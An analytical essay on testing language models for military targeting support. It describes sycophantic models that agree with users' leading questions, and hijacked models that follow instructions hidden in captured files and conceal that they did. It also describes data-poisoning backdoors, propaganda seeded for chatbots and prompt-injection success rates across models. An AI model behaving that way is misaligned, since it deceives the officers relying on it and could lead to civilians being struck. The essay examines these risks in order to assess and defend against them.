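Congress created the Pentagon's independent operational test office in 1983 because the services had an interest in favourable results for their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The services do most of the testing themselves, so the cut doesn't prove that tests have got worse, but it leaves fewer people whose careers don't depend on the results. The office also concentrates on large programmes. It might examine Maven as a whole, but it could hardly examine every assistant that a unit spends an afternoon building inside it.

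Hegseth said that "speed wins; speed dominates" and described barriers in "test and evaluation" as operational risks that the department was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the strategy, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports. Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people want it to do. The strategy covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the remark is relevant to targeting.

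A commander who skips tests has no basis for claiming that the risk of delay outweighs the risk from the model, because tests are how an army estimates that second risk. The argument against delay is still serious. A slow approval process can also lead to deaths if soldiers go without a tool that works. Some tests are duplicates, and some exist mainly to protect the people who sign the forms.

NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but it also requires testing and validation. It defines reliability much as a safety engineer would, as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The usefulness of those methods will depend on whether they specify tasks and failure rates or only general qualities. The order also calls for a test range for national security AI,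 if Congress funds it.

Practice inside the Pentagon looks uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the published account doesn't show which used general-purpose models. Still, it's a bad sign that three officials didn't know about monitoring, because that is how an army would notice that a model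 had deteriorated after an update.

A Senate bill could further reduce the independence of testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command seeking to field a system would then also judge whether it was ready.

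The job a model is validated for may also change. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it, and a new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, found that the text calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the military adopted such systems, tests of a model that waits for an officer's request would be weak evidence about one that acts first, because the officer would have a different task and less time to do it.

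Pentagon rules that took effect in September require the department's programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified, have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions, and record the models and versions used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The same rules would suit target files. A record of the model version would at least let investigators find every other file that a faulty model had helped to write.

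### Would a military model do better?

One alternative is to fine-tune a commercial model, or train it further, on military material. In November 2024, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine and the law of war. Such a model may use the right vocabulary and refuse fewer legitimate requests, but it can still answer almost any question, so testers face the same problem of defining its task. It also becomes outdated. Llama 3 is now several generations behind the leading models, and moving Defense Llama to a newer base model would mean validating it again.

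A state could instead build its own model from scratch, as Israel's Unit 8200 has tried to do. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military systems from commercial models. One of the main reasons is traceability, a complete record of the data and labour that went into a product. Armies normally require it for critical equipment, and commercial developers can't provide it for text gathered from across the web. The authors are also concerned about personal data in the models and openings for attackers.

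Khlaaf and colleagues recommend assessing whether military-only models are possible and whether they would be more accurate, but they say such models would not fix the inaccuracies of neural networks. Insulating a model would let an army know who had handled it, but not how often it confuses two buildings. Insulation might also reduce accuracy, because a government with less data and fewer engineers could end up with a weaker model.

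The paper also notes that narrow models built for a specific military purpose do better at their given task. But if the enemy covers its lorries with nets, or winter arrives, a detector that was good in June may be poor by December, and developers must retrain it on new images. They must then test it again, as they would a new version of a language model. Testing the detector is much faster, though. Software can compare its boxes with several thousand hand-marked images in minutes, so a unit could retest it every week, while a team of people takes a month to check several thousand target files from a language model.

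### Narrowing the task

The most promising reply is that an army can limit a general-purpose model to one job and validate it only for that job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon's testing process should include benchmarks that match mission needs. This only works once someone has written down the mission.

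In the warehouse case, the model might search a fixed set of reports for any mention of civilians at a given address and return the exact passages, or "none found". Software can confirm that each quoted passage exists, which rules out invented quotations. The model could still miss relevant passages or return irrelevant ones, but reviewers can count both errors. Testers could insert realistic mentions of charities and clinics into old reports, creating 3,000 cases with known answers without needing reports from a new war. The inserted sentences would have to resemble real ones, including misspelt street names. If the model version and instructions stayed fixed, the test would give a meaningful measure of how often the model makes these errors.

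A tool like this could improve precautions at modest risk. If it wrongly returns a passage, an officer loses a minute checking it, and if it misses one, staff are no worse off than before, provided they don't take "none found" as proof that the building is empty. The same method would work less well for a tool that recommends targets, because that tool's errors lead towards a strike and experts may not agree on the right answer.

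Narrowing the tool makes it less useful, because one that only searches for civilians can't work out whether several reports concern the same building. The restriction also has to hold in practice. If the validated search tool sits beside an open chat window, a tired analyst may ask the chat window whether anyone is in the building, and none of the 3,000 trials would apply to its answer.

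## Can an adversary corrupt what the model reads or learns?

An army that tests a model three thousand times and sees no mistakes learns how the model performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. In a war, the enemy has good reasons to try. The enemy may want the attacker to bomb a barn instead of a rocket store, or to kill civilians in front of cameras.

An adversary can corrupt what a language model learns or reads in three ways. In data poisoning, the adversary plants false content in the text that developers use for training. The adversary can also plant false content in documents that the model searches when an analyst asks a question. In prompt injection, the adversary hides an instruction in material the model reads, and the model follows it instead of treating it as text to analyse.

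Suppose the warehouse on the edge of town holds only flour. An old web article that calls it an army depot may have been in the model's training text, or a new copy of the article may turn up in today's search results. A file on a captured laptop may contain an instruction to leave the aid agency's report about the charity out of the model's summary. The officer then gets a fluent paragraph that describes a depot or omits the charity. An army can delete a bad page from its own library in minutes, but it can't easily remove a falsehood from a model that another organisation has trained.

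### Planted training documents

The largest public experiment on poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger phrase. They chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model would write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

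The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which here would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

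The result also held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is very different from one that makes it describe a flour store as a depot with no obvious sign of error. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the second, and more training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study shows that one person could write enough text to plant a simple backdoor, but not that anyone could misdirect a targeting tool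 this way.

A backdoor would be a serious problem for validation if it did survive. If none of the 3,000 test files contains the trigger, a perfect score doesn't show how the model behaves when the trigger appears. But the enemy must also get the trigger to the model, for instance in a message it expects the army to intercept, so the army has a second chance to stop the attack by screening what the model reads.

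### Propaganda in the search results

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the sites may be intended for chatbots, a practice it calls "LLM grooming".

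In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda cast doubt on the claim, though about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

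Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. They attribute their own results to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Almost all citations of Pravda came in response to narrow questions. When the researchers asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, about one answer in eight cited the network. According to Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, the two studies don't really contradict each other, since propaganda works best where little else is available.

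This is reassuring for people who ask chatbots about the news, but much less so for an intelligence analyst. Most questions in a targeting cell are narrow, such as what is in a warehouse on the edge of a small town. Few newspapers report that, so a planted page may be the only one on the subject. The chatbots in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising propaganda, but propaganda is hard to recognise when there is no reliable account to compare it with.

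Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the company Primer has advertised a platform that uses models to generate targeting reports automatically from open sources, such as news sites and social media. They object that misinformation campaigns and military deception make such sources much less useful to forces in the field.

### Instructions hidden in the material

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it is analysing as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as information. Trained models strongly tend to do this, but the training does not guarantee that a model will distinguish an officer's order from a sentence in a captured file that is worded like one.

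*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer.

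An attack usually counted as successful only if the model's final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant was asked to check for urgent emails, and the attack succeeded if it marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary. In a targeting cell, the missing message could be the one about the charity. The officer would see a normal summary and have no reason to look for a missing message.

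The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real enemy would probably lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Later tests show large improvements, but also large differences between models. The table gives results from two tests by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The July figures come from Anthropic and are quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The later figures come from a public tracker described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two tests may use different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little.

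| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Nemotron is an open model from Nvidia. Palantir's Shyam Sankar has said that Nvidia's open models are among those that replaced Claude in Maven, but he didn't say which ones or how Palantir protects them. An army that chose a model for its speed or licence terms could end up with one that is far easier to hijack.

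The product built around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat, a technology site, reports Anthropic's finding that attacks on a web-browsing agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is the best evidence for the defenders of these models. But by the 3/*n* rule, 129 clean scenarios are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, and the rule doesn't account for an enemy who looks for a scenario the testers left out. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

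Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that in one test of the older Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 per cent. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Maven takes in so many pages a day that an enemy would have many places to try an attack.

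None of these tests used intercepted phone calls or captured files. The closest match is probably OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in content that agents process. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.05 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. An army's main worry is hidden instructions, since the enemy doesn't have access to the analyst's chat.

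An attack can also do damage without achieving its goal. *INFUSE* (2026) judged 19.6 per cent of attacked runs compromised on average, but it also found that models did their ordinary work less well when someone had planted instructions in the material they read. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 62.6 per cent with one.

Prompt injection seems to have caused few real incidents so far. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, still ranks it as the greatest risk to applications that use language models. The small number of incidents is somewhat reassuring, but some attacks may have gone unreported because the victims didn't notice them.

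### Why commercial models give an enemy more ways in

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models enlarge the attack surface of any military system that uses them, meaning that they give an enemy more points at which to interfere with it. Developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can write, and nobody has audited all of it. Many people also write sample answers or rate the model's output during training, and an infiltrator among them could reward bad answers. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

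The argument dates from 2024, and later evidence supports some parts of it better than others. The finding about 250 documents strengthens the concern about public training text. Khlaaf and colleagues also write that attackers can always construct attacks that work on every existing model. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that carried over between models from different companies, but 95 attacks that worked on the Chinese model Qwen failed on every closed model. Hijacking rates ranged from 2 to 94 per cent, so an army's exposure depends heavily on which model it chooses.

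An enemy that knows or guesses which commercial model an army uses can also often rent the same one, or download it if it is open, and test attacks in private until one works. It couldn't do this with a detector the army had built and kept secret.

Narrow tools can also be corrupted. An enemy can fool a lorry detector with nets or plywood lorries, and can poison its training images if it can get access to them. But a detector can't follow written instructions, such as a sentence painted on a roof, so using one would remove the risk of prompt injection. That makes prompt injection one of the clearest examples of an objection specific to general-purpose models. Insulating a military model from commercial ones would protect its training data, but the model would still be exposed to prompt injection because it would have to read text written by the enemy.

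### Relying on a channel the enemy can write to

Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings hold weapons. A model that summarises intercepts flags 80 of those 100 as depots and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900. A flagged building then has an 80 in 98 chance, or about 82 per cent, of holding weapons.

Now suppose the enemy plants enough false messages to raise the number of wrongly flagged buildings from 18 to 180. The chance that a flagged building contains weapons falls to 80 in 260, or about 31 per cent. The flags look the same as before, so an officer who remembers the old success rate will keep trusting them. If he strikes every flagged building, 180 of the 260 strikes will hit buildings without weapons. The enemy chose those buildings, so they may contain far more people than a random selection would.

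A known error rate can justify relying on an unchecked report, but an enemy who can write to the channel can change that rate at any time. The commander then has to check the report by some means the enemy doesn't control. If he orders the strike without checking, he risks killing the charity's staff because of a report the enemy may have planted for that purpose.

The enemy would share the guilt for such a trick, but that doesn't excuse the commander. Additional Protocol I permits decoys and misinformation as ruses of war, so the commander must expect them. Under the protocol, one side's violations also don't release the other from its duties to civilians.

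### Classified networks, source tracking and cross-checking

Armed forces run these models on classified networks, which block some attacks by keeping outsiders away from the software. If the model can't search the live web, a new Pravda page won't reach it unless someone brings the page onto the network. The enemy also can't send the model 200 messages and see which one worked, as testers can, although the enemy might learn something from where the bombs fall.

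A classified network protects the army's secrets much better than it protects the model from deception. An intelligence network is meant to take in material from the enemy, so staff deliberately load intercepted calls and the contents of captured laptops onto it, along with anything hidden in them. The model also retains whatever it learned from the public web before it was installed.

Source tracking means recording where each document came from and showing that record beside every claim. It would help particularly against propaganda. Because the Pravda sites republish other outlets, a story on 150 of them may have a single origin, and a model that counted each page separately would report 150 confirmations. Source tracking would let an officer see that the pages all copied one post and count them as one source. This works only if the links between claims and sources are correct, and Alyukov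 and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers.

Sources in the training data are much harder to track. Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* compares AI to a plumbing system whose owners have polished the taps and largely ignored the pipes. Better records would help developers find planted documents, but developers would first need to know what to look for among hundreds of billions of tokens. An officer reading a summary also could not tell which training documents had influenced a particular sentence.

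Cross-checking is the strongest of these defences if the sources are independent. The enemy can easily plant a message on a web page and in a phone call, but sending lorries to an empty warehouse every night for two weeks while a drone watches is harder. The check also has to happen outside the model. If one model reads the call, the web page and the captured file together, an instruction in the file can affect what it writes about all three. An army could reduce this risk by having the model process each document separately, so that text in one can't change the summary of another, and by having a person read the most important originals.

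Even the tool that only searches for mentions of civilians would need such protection, because a hidden instruction might make it return "none found". Running an ordinary keyword search for the address alongside the model would catch many of these omissions, because a keyword search doesn't follow instructions.

### People are easy to deceive too

Armies deceived each other's analysts long before computers existed. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade Germany that the main landing in France would come near Calais. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant known as Curveball made up claims about mobile weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war. American analysts mostly knew him through reports from German intelligence, much as an officer may know an informant only through a model's summary.

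A defender can fairly say that the model only has to be as hard to fool as the staff it assists. An adversary can't bribe or charm it, and it can compare thousands of pages to find copied phrases. Even when Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about known falsehoods, 95 per cent of the answers didn't support those falsehoods.

Analysts and models have different weaknesses, though. An analyst who found a line in a captured file telling her to ignore an aid report would be suspicious and would probably tell her colleagues, whereas a hijacked model may follow the instruction and conceal that it did so. The same hidden text may also work wherever the model is used. Analysts and models could compensate for each other's weaknesses if the analysts read some of the original documents, but this benefit shrinks as they read fewer of them.

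An army could run an exercise to test whether a model makes its staff easier to deceive. One team would plant false material in the intelligence, and two groups of analysts, one with the model and one without, would pick targets from it. The organisers would know which buildings were harmless, so they could count how many of those each group picked.

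## Do fluent and agreeable answers weaken human review?

An officer who reads the target file before approving a strike is usually the last safeguard against false claims, whether they come from enemy deception or from the model itself. In the illustration of 1,000 target files, about 96 contained at least one false claim. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of these, about 19 get through. If they catch only 40 per cent, about 58 do. A model that makes reviewers less careful can therefore do harm even if its error rate stays the same. To offset that fall in the catch rate, the model would have to produce 32 faulty files instead of 96.

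### Relying on a machine too much, or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. An officer makes an error of omission if he approves a strike because the summary didn't mention a charity, and an error of commission if he approves it because the summary calls a flour store a depot.

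Relying on a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its reliability warrants. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita illustrate both mistakes with two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track and fire at aircraft and missiles without a person's order, although a person can stop them. The Army told Patriot crews to use the automatic mode by default, and critics said it trained them through rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system only recommended the shot and a person confirmed it, so Patriot was then working as decision support.

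The Navy gave its sailors a larger role in identifying aircraft. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Crews who distrust a machine can kill civilians too, so an army can't solve the problem just by telling its officers to be sceptical.

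Two systems and a handful of accidents are too few to show how much the organisations' policies mattered. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, argues instead that both accidents happened because the people who develop military software have too little contact with the people who use it. In another Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long. Operators could not have prevented this failure by being more alert. An officer who uses a language model is in a similar position if its developer knows that it confuses place names in some dialect and nobody has told him.

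### Experiments with aircraft and advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the analyst or algorithm as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

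People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice most often, 25 per cent of the time. The rate was about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. The advice was often correct, and people were then right to follow it, so these figures are not error rates.

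There is little evidence from the armed forces. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, including trials in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores and some other differences.

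This finding supports the case for these tools. Cadets also followed an adviser nearly twice as often if the researchers described it as well tested, which is sensible as long as the description is true. But the study can't show that military training made the difference, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets were also identifying aircraft for a little course credit, while an officer in a targeting cell may have forty files waiting.

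The AI in both experiments gave only a label, so the experiments measured reliance on something like a narrow detector. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who starts by reading a model's summary has no earlier answer to defend.

A more accurate tool can make people less watchful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This doesn't mean that armies should prefer worse tools. If a better model cut the 96 faulty files to 10 and reviewers stopped catching any, 10 would get through, which is still fewer than the earlier 19. But the army would then have no protection if the model repeated one mistake in all 1,000 files.

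### What prose adds to a label

A language model can give reasons for its recommendation and answer objections, while a detector only displays a yellow box. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper from the European think tank cep, argue that this makes automation bias worse, because an untrained operator can't easily tell a sound recommendation from a plausible fabrication in equally confident prose. They are probably right, but the research they cite is about how persuasive language models are and did not test operators in a targeting cell.

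Some experiments with people who were not reviewing targets support this objection. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one, so "The building is a depot" sounds confident even if the model had little basis for it. People who had started with an overconfident model also found it hard to correct their impression of it later. The models in both studies are now old, but the findings are mainly about readers, who probably haven't changed as much.

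Reasons can help a reviewer check a model's answer. If the model writes that lorries arrive at night, an officer can check the drone footage, whereas a score of 0.87 gives him nothing to look up. But an officer with only two minutes can probably judge only whether the reasons sound plausible, and a language model is good at making them sound that way. If he objects, the model will reply, and the exchange may feel like a discussion with a colleague who has thought about the case.

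A model may also be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with what its user seems to believe or want. Researchers often trace sycophancy to raters' preference for agreeable answers during training. This preference may also contribute to fabrication.

### "Is this building still a naval facility?"

Suppose an analyst is updating the file on a building near a harbour. The file lists the building as a naval facility, but the navy left six years ago and a clinic moved in. She asks a language model, "Is this building still a naval facility?"

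If an analyst asks whether a building is "still" a naval facility, her question implies that it was one and suggests that she expects a yes. The software may first search the army's documents for text that resembles the question. Old reports that use the words "naval facility" will rank highly, while a health ministry's list of clinics may not appear. The model then writes an answer from her question and the old reports, and if it tends to agree with users, it may write that the building "remains in use by the navy, consistent with earlier reporting".

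The model's answer came from the analyst's own question and from reports much like the ones behind the file, so the file and the model only seem to be two separate sources. This can happen even if the model fabricates nothing, every quotation is accurate, and the old reports were true when someone wrote them.

The wording of the question also changes how much a "yes" is worth. Suppose the analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that the navy is still there, and that the model would say yes 95 per cent of the time if it were. If she had asked neutrally what the building is used for now, the model might wrongly name the navy 10 per cent of the time. An answer that named the navy should then make her about 96 per cent sure:

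(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96.

If the leading question raises the rate of wrong yeses to 60 per cent, the same calculation gives only 79 per cent. The answer may be word for word the same, but an analyst who doesn't realise her wording mattered will be far too confident in it.

### How far wording changes an answer

The invented 60 per cent may be too high or too low for any particular model, but wording has large effects. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They added a user's opinion, right or wrong, in 21 wordings. A wrong opinion reduced every model's accuracy. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28 per cent. Attributing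 the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut it by 16 points.

Intelligence reports often say "we assess", so analysts may habitually use something like the most harmful wording. Telling the models that the answer was for a very important project, rather than that the user was just curious, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. An officer therefore shouldn't expect a model to resist his opinion because he has told it that lives are at stake. Larger models gave way less often, and the study did not include the leading closed models. Its questions also came without documents that might have given the models more reason to disagree.

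Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on personal choices with no right answer, such as a cat's name or a job offer. Newer models agreed less when the user ended the question with "right?" than when the user asked neutrally, which suggests that developers have made progress. But when the user said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on".

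Developers may therefore have fixed one form of sycophancy but not others closely related to it. An army could test its model with "This is a depot, right?", conclude that the model will contradict its users, and then deploy it among staff who write "We've settled on the depot".

Asking the model to reconsider is not a reliable check either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers across seven tasks. A model may change its answer only because the analyst seemed to doubt it. The paper mainly warns that sycophancy scores depend on how researchers set up the test, so a score from one test may not predict behaviour in another.

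### What agreement does to the user's judgement

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how an agreeable model could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose the analyst holds several hypotheses about the building with probabilities p(h). She tells the model one of them, h*, and it replies with an example d that fits h*. She updates her beliefs as if d were a fresh observation of the world. But the model chose d to match a hypothesis drawn from her own beliefs. If many analysts did this, their average belief afterwards would be

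average of p(h | d) = p(h),

the same as before. As a group they would have learned nothing. Each of them, however, would become more confident in the hypothesis she happened to mention, and the confidence would grow with every further exchange.

In one experiment, 557 people used a GPT-5.1 chatbot to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from the chatbot. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

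| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People did no worse with a fifth version, which the researchers told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery. That makes the problem harder to notice, because an officer can recognise and discount praise more easily than he can tell which documents a model left out.

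A five-minute number puzzle is very different from the work of a targeting cell, and the people who saw random numbers also dropped out more often. Still, the task resembles the analyst's in one important way, because accurate information can fit a guess without proving it. The numbers 8, 10, 12 are correct and fit "goes up by two", just as an old report can be accurate and fit "naval facility".

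People also tend to like agreeable models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one were more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve the conflict. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Emil Michael's report that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude is therefore weak evidence that those versions suit the work better.

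### Can training and procedure fix this?

Defenders mention training most often as a remedy, and the West Point results give it some support. But the nine-country study suggests that a short course could backfire, because people with a little background in AI relied on it most. Useful training would let officers practise on files with known errors and tell them which errors they missed. Developers and commanders would also have to tell officers about changes to the model.

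Analysts can also ask questions that don't contain the answer, such as "What is this building used for now, and when did anyone last confirm it?" They can also ask both "What shows that the navy is still there?" and "What shows that the navy has left?" *SWAY* (2026) measured sycophancy in a similar way, by nudging a model towards a position and then away from it, and found that six models mostly agreed more with whichever position the user favoured. If the model agrees both times, the analyst should ignore both answers and go back to the documents. Software could ask both questions automatically, so that a tired analyst wouldn't have to remember to do it.

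A stronger measure is to make a reviewer judge the case from the original material before seeing what the model wrote. This could also make a second reviewer much more useful. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of faulty files independently, only about four of the 96 get past both. If both start from the same summary and miss the same things, about 19 do. But the first reviewer must then do much of the reading that the model was supposed to save. A compromise would be to require independent reading only for the two or three claims on which the case for a strike depends.

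Visible sources can help too. In the harbour example, a link to the old report with its date in large type might make the analyst stop. But links show only what the model used, so they wouldn't reveal the list of clinics the search missed. Confidence scores are also of limited help. *What Large Language Models Know* found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that people may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are accurate on average.

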